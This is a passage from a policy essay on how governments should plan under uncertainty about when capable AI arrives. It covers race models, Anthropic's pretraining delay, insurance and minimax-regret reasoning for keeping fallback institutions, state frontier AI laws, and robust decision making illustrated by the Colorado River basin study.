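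Waiting to regulate AI can also hurt businesses because, as Rinehart accepts, the regulator's flexibility leaves companies with legal uncertainty. In his paper on adoption, Gans cites a study of medical implants in which patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability, so leaving AI to the courts may discourage innovation too. Rinehart's argument is strong against detailed rules that would be hard to repeal, but much weaker against a reporting duty or a temporary restriction that expires unless the legislature renews it.

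### When a rival may not wait

A planner with no competitors can wait and lose only the benefits of the delay. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, considers two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do every kind of mental work. The first to deploy it ends the race. If the AI is safe, that country takes the prize, and if it isn't, both countries suffer the same catastrophe. When the winner takes everything, their payoffs are:

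Going first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

Coming second = −(1 − π)D

π is the chance that the AI is safe, V the value of the prize, D the cost of the catastrophe, and I the cost of deployment. The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D may be.

Suppose two countries can each deploy an AI that has an 80% chance of being safe. The first to deploy gains 100 if the AI is safe, both lose 1,000 if it is not, and deployment costs 10. The expected value of going first is −130, and that of coming second is −200. Each country therefore rushes to deploy AI that it expects to do more harm than good, though both would be better off if neither did. Waiting loses its value because it doesn't protect a country if the other deploys unsafe AI.

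Concern about safety can make the race worse. If a country thinks its rival's AI has only a 70% chance of being safe, coming second is worth −300, which gives it even more reason to hurry. Tan expects a smaller accident to change little by itself, because it would only persuade both countries that D is larger.

Tan's remedies change the payoffs. In the example, a country would let its rival go first if it expected to pay an extra 350 after causing a catastrophe. Nobody could collect that money after such a catastrophe, which is presumably why Tan suggests making countries set it aside beforehand. Promising the loser at least 44% of the prize would also work. Reliable monitoring could let the leader take its time while the rival was far behind, but learning that the leader was nearly finished might make the rival rush in desperation.

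All this assumes that if one country holds back, the other will deploy anyway. Other models allow for restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep choosing how fast to advance. The firms can sustain endless racing when risk is low but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium. In its model, racing gives a smaller advantage when technological uncertainty is high.

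A rival's speed may also depend on the leader's. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, because the Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. Competition probably reduces the value of waiting a good deal, but Tan's conclusion that it falls to zero holds only if nothing can slow the rival down.

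Most public services aren't in a race like this. A tax office that keeps its inspectors for another two years won't lose taxpayers to a foreign tax office. If a minister says that competition leaves no time for a trial, they should be able to say which competitor they mean.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has competitors, but in November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had chosen to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No safety incident prompted the delay.

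A six-week delay can be a large part of one company's lead and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay.

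Rules that restrict the research itself should have more effect. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next one. Lifland expects this to delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's forecasting model and find a delay of about four months to superintelligence. The delays are this short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting the work of making AI more capable to 15% of companies' computing power would gain about a year.

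The delay was meant to make Anthropic's model safer or harder to steal, but the estimated gain of two or three days doesn't measure whether it will, or include any effect on other companies. Tan gives Amodei as an example of someone who races because he trusts his own safety work more than his rivals'. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects that description and hopes that careful practices will spread as companies compete for staff and customers. If other companies do copy the delay, it may matter more than the estimate indicates. Until they do, a court service that wants more time to train interpreters before the software arrives has gained about two or three days.

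## Weighing the losses if AI comes late and if it comes early

A government planning for AI can go wrong in two ways. It can close institutions because it expects AI to replace them, and then wait years for AI that can do the work. Or it can assume that AI is decades away, and then face powerful systems that nobody in government knows how to test or restrict.

| | AI comes late and the old institutions have gone | AI comes early and the government is unprepared |
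|---|---|---|
| What is missing | Trained staff, records and working offices | People who can test AI, legal powers to restrict it, and money for displaced workers |
| Who loses most | People who rely on public services, and the taxpayers who pay to rebuild them | The workers AI replaces first, and victims of its misuse, including people abroad |
| What money and time can repair | Most services, within about a decade | Lost wages, and some of the damage to businesses and computer systems |
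| What nothing can repair | Missing data, months spent in jail, deaths while services were down | Deaths, and a permanent loss of human control over AI |

The worst outcome of an early arrival is far worse than the worst outcome of a late one. If AI comes late, a country that closed its interpreting schools too soon can hire teachers from countries that kept theirs, but no other country could put things right if AI escaped human control.

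An unprepared government may also do damage by acting in a hurry. Caleb Watney, who heads public policy at the funder Coefficient Giving, points out in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that US policy often stays the same for years and then changes all at once. The September 11 attacks led to the PATRIOT Act and the Department of Homeland Security, and the US created NASA within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik. Watney expects at least one such moment for AI. If nobody has prepared good proposals by then, legislators may pass symbolic laws or rules that the industry wrote for them.

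A government can make both mistakes at once by dismissing its statisticians and hiring nobody who understands AI. It can also protect itself against both with the same spending, since a working unemployment insurance scheme, for instance, is useful whether AI comes early or late.

### The insurance argument

People who want to keep old institutions often argue that the money will hardly matter if AI succeeds. The argument has four steps:

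1. If AI comes on time and works as hoped, the country will be much richer.
2. The richer people are, the less an extra dollar matters to them.
3. If AI is late, the country will be poorer than it expected, and people will need the old institutions.
4. A fallback therefore costs people little in the future where it goes unused, and helps them in the future where they are short of money.

Suppose the average household will have $150,000 a year if AI comes on time and $50,000 if it comes late. A fallback costs each household $500. Without one, each household loses $1,500 if AI is late. In dollars alone, the fallback is worth buying if the chance of a late arrival is above one in three, because $500 is a third of $1,500.

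To allow for the diminishing value of money, economists often assume that losing 1% of your income hurts about as much whether you are rich or poor. The $500 is 1% of the poorer household's income but only a third of 1% of the richer one's. If p is the chance that AI comes late and ln is the natural logarithm, the gain from having the fallback is:

Gain = p × ln(49,500/48,500) − (1 − p) × ln(150,000/149,500)

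This is positive when p is above about 14%. At a 25% chance of a late arrival, someone who accounts for the diminishing value of money would buy the fallback, but someone who counts only dollars would not. If the value of an extra dollar falls faster with wealth, so that a household three times as rich values it a ninth as much, the threshold drops to about 5%.

But the government has to pay for the fallback before anyone is rich. If it uses this year's taxes, while every household still has $50,000, the $500 hurts just as much whether or not AI later comes on time, and the threshold goes back to 33%. The 14% threshold applies only if the government borrows the money and repays it after it knows whether AI came on time. Borrowing for the fallback is much safer than relying on AI to solve the whole national debt problem, because households could repay $500 even if AI came late, and the 14%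 already accounts for that.

An average income of $150,000 may also hide large differences. In the permanent displacement scenario that Dynan and colleagues modelled, all the extra income goes to owners of capital. A clerk who lost a $50,000 job would miss $500 at least as much as before, so paying for the fallback would be a small burden only if the government taxed the people who had gained.

### When money matters most just before AI arrives

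The insurance argument assumes that money will be plentiful if AI comes early. But there may first be a short period when money is exceptionally useful because it can pay for safety tests, better security and competent officials, and the country will get rich only if that period goes well.

This is one more reason to follow Toby Ord's advice and give early arrival extra weight. In his essay for Forethought, Ord also points out that fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later, so each of them can make more difference. Some investors already act on similar reasoning. A philanthropist who wants AI to go well might buy options on AI companies' shares, because the options pay most when AI is advancing fastest, which is also when the philanthropist's grants would do the most good.

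Suppose the government in the example could instead spend the same $500 per household on preparing for early AI. With a 25% chance of a late arrival, early arrival is three times as likely, but households would then be richer and a dollar would matter only a third as much to them. These effects cancel out, so preparation is the better use of the money if it would save each household more than about $1,500, which is what the fallback saves if AI is late. A serious accident with AI could easily cost more than that.

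So a government that could afford only one of the two should probably choose preparation, provided the preparation would work. But it can usually afford both. Watney estimates that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US office that tests advanced AI models, could do every task it has under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for about $84 million a year, which is less than a dollar per American household.

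Skilled people are harder to find than $84 million because AI companies can pay engineers many times what a government can. Watney expects a shortage of people, rather than funding, to hold back new AI institutions. A good statistician assigned to test AI models has less time for the employment survey, and ministers' attention is also limited.

### Precaution against harm that nobody can undo

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) proposes an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. Under this principle, if a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. The judge Richard Posner applied this reasoning to climate change, arguing that modest emissions cuts now would make it cheaper to slow or stop warming later.

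In one sense everything people do is irreversible, since a couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, suggests that people who worry about irreversible damage usually mean one of two more specific things. Sometimes they mean that the damage would be very expensive or slow to undo. In this sense, permanence matters only if the loss is also large. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but nobody takes special precautions against it. At other times they mean that the lost thing is unique, as a species is, and that money can't replace it.

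A government can pay to rebuild a permit office, but it can't buy back a missing year of weather readings or a year that a defendant spent in jail waiting for an interpreter. Sunstein concludes that people shouldn't treat such losses as sums of money. He doesn't conclude that they must protect unique things at any price, so a minister still has to decide how much to spend on the interpreters.

Precaution against one lasting harm can also risk another. Sunstein accepts this himself, and writes that regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". A country that burns less coal to protect the climate may build more nuclear power stations, which carry lasting risks of their own. Strict rules on nuclear power have done harm too. According to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that more nuclear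 power would have prevented. Similarly, if a health service keeps out a good diagnostic AI as a precaution, patients may die whom the AI would have saved.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* replies that the risks on the two sides are often unequal. Saving energy, for example, could let the US do without many offshore oil wells, and it carries no comparable danger. Keeping weather stations open is similar, because the government risks wasting some salaries to avoid losing readings forever.

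Keeping a fallback is usually easier to defend than banning the new technology. A hospital can let AI read its scans and still train some radiologists. Its patients benefit from the AI straight away, and the precaution costs only money. Refusing to use the AI could save some lives and lose others, so the hospital couldn't use Sunstein's principle to decide without estimating how many.

### When a vast loss outweighs everything else

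In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) also recommends precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. One of his reasons is that people sometimes underestimate how much a catastrophic loss matters, even when it is unlikely. Another is that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. A minister asked to fund AI testing faces the same temptation, because the benefits may come only under a successor.

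But a large enough possible loss can justify almost anything. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the world $1,000 trillion. A project that cuts its probability by one in a million is then worth $1 billion, and a project that cuts it by one in 100,000 is worth $10 billion. Nobody can measure differences that small, so the money may go to whoever makes the boldest claim. Either project might also raise the risk slightly, which would do more than $1 billion in harm.

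The losses are harder to weigh if human extinction counts as an infinite loss, as some scholars hold. Any measure with any chance of preventing extinction would then be justified, whatever its downsides. Winter and Bullock object that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the same reasoning could assign infinite value to both a ban on AI and a crash programme to build it. They also doubt that restricting AI in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely, because research would continue in authoritarian countries.

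Ord puts the probability that transformative AI arrives within five years at about 1 in 5, which is not tiny, but one office or one law may make only a tiny difference to how it goes. An official who wants money for such an office should therefore explain how it would reduce the danger and what would show that it wasn't working, rather than rely on the size of the catastrophe.

### "Radical Optionality" as insurance against early arrival

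Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to build up quickly their ability to regulate well later. They rest this on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what good or harm it will bring, or how best to manage it.
- A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
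- Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

They don't argue for the first assumption, but most forecasts in this field support it. Libertarians might dispute the third. Winter and Bullock answer that hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. AI may never be that dangerous, but it could be much less dangerous and still need some oversight.

The fourth is the most important, because it applies rebuild time to institutions that don't exist yet. If a government needs four years to hire experts and set up secure testing, and will get only one year's warning, it has to start at least three years before the warning comes. Watney notes that governments took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and thinks they will have far less time to respond to AI.

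Winter and Bullock want companies to publish their safety policies and to report more sensitive facts to a government office in confidence. Auditors would check whether the policies were adequate and whether the companies followed them. The law would protect employees who reported serious dangers. Governments would test models themselves, help companies guard against theft, and hire more experts than they currently need, perhaps with a reserve of people from industry to call on in an emergency.

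They also want rules that a regulator can update without new legislation. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on top of another model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have needed a new law to cover such models.

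For similar reasons, Winter and Bullock oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it probably wouldn't soon replace any state rules it abolished. They also leave wider emergency powers out of their plan because a government could use them against its opponents.

Winter and Bullock accept that most of these measures would be redundant if AI progress stalled. The plan is therefore a bet on early arrival, but one that would lose little if AI came late. Watney makes the same point with the example of buying a fire extinguisher when you don't expect your house to burn down.

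Winter and Bullock go much further and say that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on this. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would still pay for itself a thousand times over, because the other 5% could improve the most important invention in history. A 5% chance isn't tiny, but they don't say how big the improvement would be, and they leave out the chance that the measure does harm. Two measures can also compete for the same few experts. CAISI's $84 million can be justified without such an argument, because it would be good value even if it only helped the government buy better software.

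### Would companies hardly notice?

Winter and Bullock say their measures would place only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. In the essay's announcement, they grant that some safety measures hold back innovation, but say theirs wouldn't do so significantly.

Their best evidence is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. About five AI companies would each have had to email the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, once every few months. None of the affected companies objected to the basic idea. Preparing the contents would have taken more work than sending an email, but leading companies already test their models for dangers and publish safety policies, so the claim seems right for them.

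The argument is less convincing for the rest of the plan. Auditors need to see trade secrets, and Winter and Bullock concede that audits are "not quite as light-touch" as reports. They also concede that reporting duties could become onerous and that very broad whistleblower protection might help employees steal secrets. They trust good design to prevent these problems. But elsewhere in the essay they say that governments have been terrible at predicting technology and that regulations are hard to change. A reporting duty that starts as one email could therefore grow and be hard to cut back.

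Security could cost the most. Winter and Bullock want voluntary standards, but they suggest making compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts, which a company that sells to the government could hardly refuse. Protecting a model from a foreign intelligence agency is unlikely to be cheap. The protection may well be worth the money, since a stolen model can't be recalled, but that doesn't mean companies would hardly notice the expense.

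Companies may worry more about what officials do with their new capacity. In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) admits that libertarians may fear the government will invent problems to use that capacity on, and that nobody can guarantee it won't. Bullock answers that if the public suddenly demands action, companies will be better off with a competent regulator.

That is a good answer if the regulator stays competent. One reader commented on the article that the Supreme Court had just ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence, in June 2026, which would make it hard to build an expert staff there. Winter and Bullock rely on Congress and the White House to keep regulators in check, but a company whose problem was the White House would be reassured only by the check from Congress.

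### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three states have passed laws that do part of what Winter and Bullock want. California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

California and New York require large AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophic harm. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. Winter and Bullock point out that California's new whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. Other employees who noticed something alarming would have to rely on the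 state's general law, which protects people who report illegal acts.

Illinois's law is similar, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of large developers. The audits will be annual from 2028.

A report within 72 hours may reach officials while they can still limit the damage, although the company might not yet understand what went wrong. A yearly audit arrives much later but can find problems that the company missed or chose not to disclose. A state with only the reports has to rely on the company for much of what it knows.

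The extra burden of having three laws is probably modest. A company that meets New York's deadline will usually meet California's too, if the states count the same events as incidents. The Illinois audits are the heaviest duty, and they may come too late to help if transformative AI arrives very early, since Kokotajlo's April median forecast for an automated coder was mid-2028.

It is less certain that the states can use the information. Winter and Bullock would rather the federal government collected detailed confidential reports, because they think most state governments can't handle them securely or make much use of them. New York might receive an excellent report within three days and have nobody who could act on it. Its revenue threshold also spares small companies the paperwork, even though a small company could build a powerful model, as DeepSeek's low training costs suggest.

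### Agreements that are possible only while nobody knows

The advice to stay flexible assumes that a government will have at least as many good choices later as it has now. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes cases in which waiting removes the best choice. Like insurance, some bargains over the gains from AI must be made before the outcome is known, while both sides could still lose.

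Forethought's main example is a deal between the US and China. Suppose that without a deal, one country will end up with 10,000 units of resources and the other with 1, and each has an even chance of winning. Suppose also that each values equal proportional gains equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Each country would then value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to take 5,000 each would give both countries fifty times that amount.

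If p is the chance that the US would win, the amount left over after giving each country as much as its gamble is worth to it is:

Surplus = 10,000 − 10⁴ᵖ − 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾

| Chance that the US would win | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

Suppose the odds are even today, but news next year will give one country or the other a 90% chance. Whichever country it favours, the surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016. Forethought proves that, on average, news can never increase the surplus. A country that is ahead may hold out for better terms, but the other can offer it a larger share to sign now. This reverses the usual advice to wait before taking irreversible steps, because here learning more makes the later decision worse.

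The calculation assumes that both countries agree on the odds. If each believed it had a 90% chance of winning, each would want at least 3,981 units, so they could still split the 10,000. If each believed it had a 95% chance, each would want at least 6,310, and no deal would be possible. Leaders who valued every extra unit equally would also gain nothing from a deal. These limits are serious because leaders in a race tend to be confident and don't always dislike risk.

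Enforcement is harder, since a country that becomes sure of winning has a strong incentive to break the agreement. Forethought suggests the two countries could grow in step and inspect each other, much as the US and the Soviet Union did under their nuclear arms treaties. They might also build AI systems that enforced the terms automatically. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not. Inspection would be difficult if one side could build the decisive technology in secret.

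Private deals could help with the gap in the insurance argument. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if AI brings a windfall and 10 if it doesn't, with even odds. Bob dislikes risk, while Annie is indifferent to it. If Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 after a windfall and she agrees to pay him 8 if none comes, her average rises from 55 to 66. Bob gains too, because his original prospects were worth as much to him as a guaranteed 31.6 units, and the deal raises that to 35.5. A government in Bob's position could sell investors a share of its future tax revenue from AI and spend the money on fallbacks now. It would then bear the cost mainly if the country became rich.

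People can also sign away too much before they understand what it is worth. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and quickly sold theirs for very little, and a few insiders became enormously rich. Forethought therefore wants to start with limited deals. For example, a law might stop people from staking more than a tenth of their future claims and let a judge cancel a deal that was clearly unwise when they made it. Agreements between countries could have an expiry date or a review, like the one the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed after thirty years.

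Taxes may be the most practical place to apply this. Congress could now pass a higher tax on capital that would start only if wages' share of national income fell sharply. If it waits, the winners may become strong enough to block the tax, as Dynan and colleagues fear. Many Americans live on a salary and also have a pension invested in shares, and they can't yet tell whether AI will make them richer or poorer. They might accept such a tax today as insurance, but those AI had made richer would be much less likely to vote for it in 2035.

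## Choosing when nobody agrees on the odds

Whether a fallback is worth keeping depends on how likely AI is to do the institution's work. In the service example, the reserve core is the best plan when that chance is between about 23% and 91%. If a minister's three advisers put the chance at 20%, 63% and 95%, the first would recommend keeping everything, the second keeping the core, and the third closing the service. The minister may have to set the budget before there is enough evidence to settle the disagreement.

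*Deep uncertainty* is a situation where the parties to a decision can't agree on the probabilities or on the model that would give them. The definition in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, RAND, 2003) also includes disagreement about how good or bad the outcomes would be. A finance ministry and a patients' group might have identical views about medical software and still disagree about closing a clinic, because the ministry judges the outcome by money and the group by missed appointments.

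Analysts who need agreed odds can get stuck when there are none, or they can settle on a best guess and recommend the policy that suits it. That policy may turn out badly if the guess is wrong. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, warns that relying on predictions can be dangerous when the world is changing fast.

For the Chicago world's fair of 1893, 74 well-known commentators predicted what American life would be like in the 1990s. One expected businesses to communicate by electric transmissions. Another thought rising productivity would make three hours a long day's work. Some of the commentators turned out to be good forecasters, but nobody in 1893 could have known which ones.

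### Looking for futures in which a plan fails

*Robust decision making* is a method that tests policies against many futures and looks for those that do acceptably in most of them. As Lempert and colleagues describe it, analysts and officials work through four steps, usually more than once:

1. List the actions the government could take, the uncertainties it can't control, the models that connect these to results, and the measures by which different people would judge the results.
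2. Use a computer to run the actions through a large number of futures, from hundreds to millions.
3. Search for futures in which the most promising plan does badly, and work out what they have in common.
4. Revise the plan so that it copes better, and test it again.

For the court interpreters, the actions might be to stop training, to carry on, or to train a small class each year. The uncertainties would include when the software becomes good enough and how early the interpreters retire. The model would calculate how many hearings had no interpreter. The measures might include the cost to the treasury and the months that defendants spend in jail. After ten thousand runs, the analysts might find that stopping training goes badly mainly when the software is late and interpreters also retire early. The ministry would then know to watch for both, and might add a bonus for interpreters who stay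 on.

Lempert and colleagues want a computer to do the searching because people easily ignore inconvenient facts. People still have to suggest the plans and decide which results matter.

In the book, Lempert and colleagues try the method on global economic growth and the environment over the 21st century. Every fixed policy did badly in some futures. A policy with ten-year environmental milestones, adjusted each year, did better, but still did badly in some. They then let governments relax the milestones if the cost rose too high. This version did well in a wide range of futures by four standards of success. It still failed in a few, so a government that adopted it would be betting that those futures wouldn't happen.

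### The Colorado River in 23,508 futures

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people and 4.5 million acres of farmland. In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that helps manage the river, began the Colorado River Basin Study with the seven states that share the water. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) cites the unexpected length and severity of the basin's drought, and the wide range of projections for river flow and water demand, as signs of deep uncertainty.

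RAND's analysts combined many possible patterns of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for how the reservoirs would operate. This gave 23,508 futures, which a model simulated month by month from 2012 to 2060. One test was whether the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, would stay at least 1,000 feet above sea level.

Under the existing rules, it fell below that level in many futures. The danger came when the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) The historical record already contained conditions like these, so the states couldn't dismiss the danger as one found only in climate models.

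The study then tested four packages of measures. In each, a simulated manager tracked the levels of the two main reservoirs and the flow over the past five years, and started the next measure on a list when these fell too low. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that protected Lake Mead best cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmental measures cost about $5 billion a year and protected the lake less.

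Saving water in cities and on farms and removing salt from groundwater helped under almost all river conditions, according to *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012). The basin's managers have since gone ahead with the least-regret options.

Evan Bloom later compared plans that add measures gradually with two fixed plans, carrying on as before and building everything. The first fixed plan did badly when the river was dry, and the second when it was wet. The gradual plans were better balanced, but they still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest, because past flows are a poor guide to later ones. Bloom also found that if the driest group of futures had a probability of about 30%, the study's measures would probably not be enough, and the states would need something more drastic, such as new water markets.

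People can still misread such a study. In its scenarios based on climate models, the median fall in the river's flow over fifty years was about 9%. Inkstain's *plan for a specific bad news future on the colorado* (2014) criticizes readers for treating this number as a forecast and arguing for policies to fit it. A minister would make the same mistake by planning for 2030 after hearing that it is the median date for expert-level AI.

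The study also did not settle who should get less water. Cohen (2026) reports in *From 'draconian' to 'disappointed,' reactions flow in on new fed plan* that the federal government published its own ten-year plan in July 2026, after years of stalled negotiations. The plan cuts supplies to Arizona, California and Nevada but leaves reductions in the upstream states voluntary, according to *Federal plan makes steep Colorado River water cuts* (Bolster, 2026). People can agree that saving water is sensible in almost any future and still disagree about whose farms should do it. Similarly, a cabinet that agreed to keep reserve cores might argue for years about which ministry should pay for them.

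### Planning the switches in advance

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* is a related method in which planners map out several sequences of policies and decide in advance when to switch from one to another. Robust decision making helps them find a plan that works in many possible futures. A pathway map adds information about which policies can follow others, how long each switch takes, and which steps are hard to reverse.

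Bloom drew a map of this kind for the Colorado River. On one path, new supplies and savings reach 2.1 million acre-feet a year by 2030, when managers review what they have learned. They then raise the total to more than 3.6 million over the next decade if the evidence points to a severe decline in the river, but can do less if the river looks healthier.

A map for the service example could start with the reserve core. From there, the government could close the service at once or expand the core back to full service over two years. After closure, it could restore the service only by rebuilding it, which would take four years and cost $600 million. If the public needed the full service again in 2034, the government would have to start expanding the core by 2032 or start rebuilding a closed service by 2030.

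It would therefore need a *trigger*, a measurable condition set in advance that starts, expands or ends a policy. The trigger could be based on the share of the AI's decisions that independent auditors find wrong. The signal would have to come before the last safe date for the switch, so a government that had closed the service would need clear evidence two years sooner than one that had kept a core of it.

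Lempert and colleagues warn that officials may pretend to be flexible so that they can leave a hard choice to somebody else. The federal decision on the Colorado River could turn out to be real flexibility or this kind of avoidance. The Interior Department (2026) set a broad framework for ten years but issued detailed guidelines only for 2027 and 2028. This lets it respond to the drought, but it also postpones the argument over later cuts.

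### A regret table for the service

Officials who can't agree on the odds can still compare plans by their regret. Lempert and colleagues take the formula from the statistician Leonard Savage:

Regret of a plan in a future = yield of the best plan in that future − yield of this plan in that future

For the service example, the results in millions of dollars are:

| Plan | Yield if AI suffices | Yield if AI fails | Regret if AI suffices | Regret if AI fails | Largest regret |
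|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 500 | −900 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Keep the core | 425 | −125 | 75 | 125 | 125 |
| Keep everything | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Here that plan is the core, and choosing it requires no estimate of how likely AI is to succeed.

The example assumes that the public loses $200 million a year without a service, but keeping the core has the smallest maximum regret for any loss from zero to about $388 million a year. Above that, keeping everything is better.

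But the table assumes that the core will work. Suppose the officials add a future in which AI fails and the core has decayed too, perhaps because its staff have lost their skills. The core then yields −975, because failure costs the full $1,400 million, while the other two plans yield the same as in the original future where AI fails.

| Plan | Regret if AI suffices | Regret if AI fails and the core works | Regret if AI fails and the core has decayed | Largest regret |
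|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Keep the core | 75 | 125 | 975 | 975 |
| Keep everything | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

Keeping everything now ranks first and the core ranks last. The officials added a possibility to the list without learning anything new about AI, and the rule would produce the same ranking even if they gave that possibility one chance in a thousand. But if AI has a 63% chance of sufficing and the core has a 1% chance of having decayed, the core is worth about $218 million more than full retention on average. An agency head who wants to save every job therefore has a reason to get the decayed core onto the list, and a finance minister who wants cuts has a reason to keep it off.

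The recommendation also depends on which plans are compared. Suppose a new plan is to close the service and sell its buildings and equipment, which would yield 1,000 if AI suffices and −2,000 if it fails. Nobody applying the rule would choose this plan, because its maximum regret is 2,000. But it raises the best possible yield if AI suffices from 500 to 1,000, which raises the maximum regret from keeping everything to 1,000. Closure without the sale now has the smallest maximum regret, at 900, so adding the plan changes the recommendation from keeping the whole staff to dismissing them.

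Savage knew that the rule had faults. Lempert and colleagues list several, including that it can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters, that people can manipulate it by misstating their views, and that it gives an opinion the same weight whether one person holds it or a thousand do.

They would still rather include too many futures than too few. They count a future as plausible unless available information rules it out, and they think leaving out an important future does more harm than including an impossible one. If the result depends on one future, the analysts can examine it more closely and remove it if it proves impossible. By this standard, the decayed core belongs in the table until somebody shows that the core couldn't decay.

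Robust decision making differs from the minimax rule mainly in that an analyst who finds a future in which the core fails tries to improve the core before giving up on it. Suppose that for another $10 million a year the government could test the core regularly and repair any weakness. The core would then yield 375 if AI suffices and −175 if it fails. Its largest regret would be 175, much less than the 500 from keeping the whole staff. The risk that the core decays is therefore a better reason to pay for tests than to keep everyone.

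### Does refusing to name the odds hide them?

Bayesians, who express uncertainty as probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives, can object that this procedure relies on unstated odds. Suppose an official thinks AI has a 63% chance of sufficing but keeps the whole staff in case the core decays. On the example's figures, that makes sense only if the core is at least 70% likely to have decayed by the time the government needs it. The official may never have stated or even considered that probability, so others may have had no chance to dispute it. Leaving a future off the list also amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

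Lempert and colleagues have a good reply. They object only to starting with probabilities, because people can't give sensible odds for dozens of unknowns that affect one another. Once the analysis has narrowed these to the few that matter, they are willing to use probabilities, and they recommend asking how different the odds would have to be to change the decision.

In the service example, advisers can disagree widely about the odds and still make the same choice. As long as the core works, an adviser who gives AI a 30% chance and one who gives it 90% should both choose the core, so they don't need to agree on the odds. Advisers at 20% and 95% would choose differently, but neither would lose much by accepting the core. By their own odds, it would cost the first $15 million and the second $32.5 million. Closing the service would cost the first $620 million, and keeping everything would cost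 the second $430 million.

The Bayesians seem right about a problem as small as this one. A range of odds is more informative than a largest regret, and it is harder to manipulate by adding an absurd plan. An official who can calculate the range should publish it, along with the odds behind the final choice. The Bayesians' objection is weaker for the Colorado River, where anyone setting odds honestly would have to cover the flow, the demand for water and every way the two might be related.

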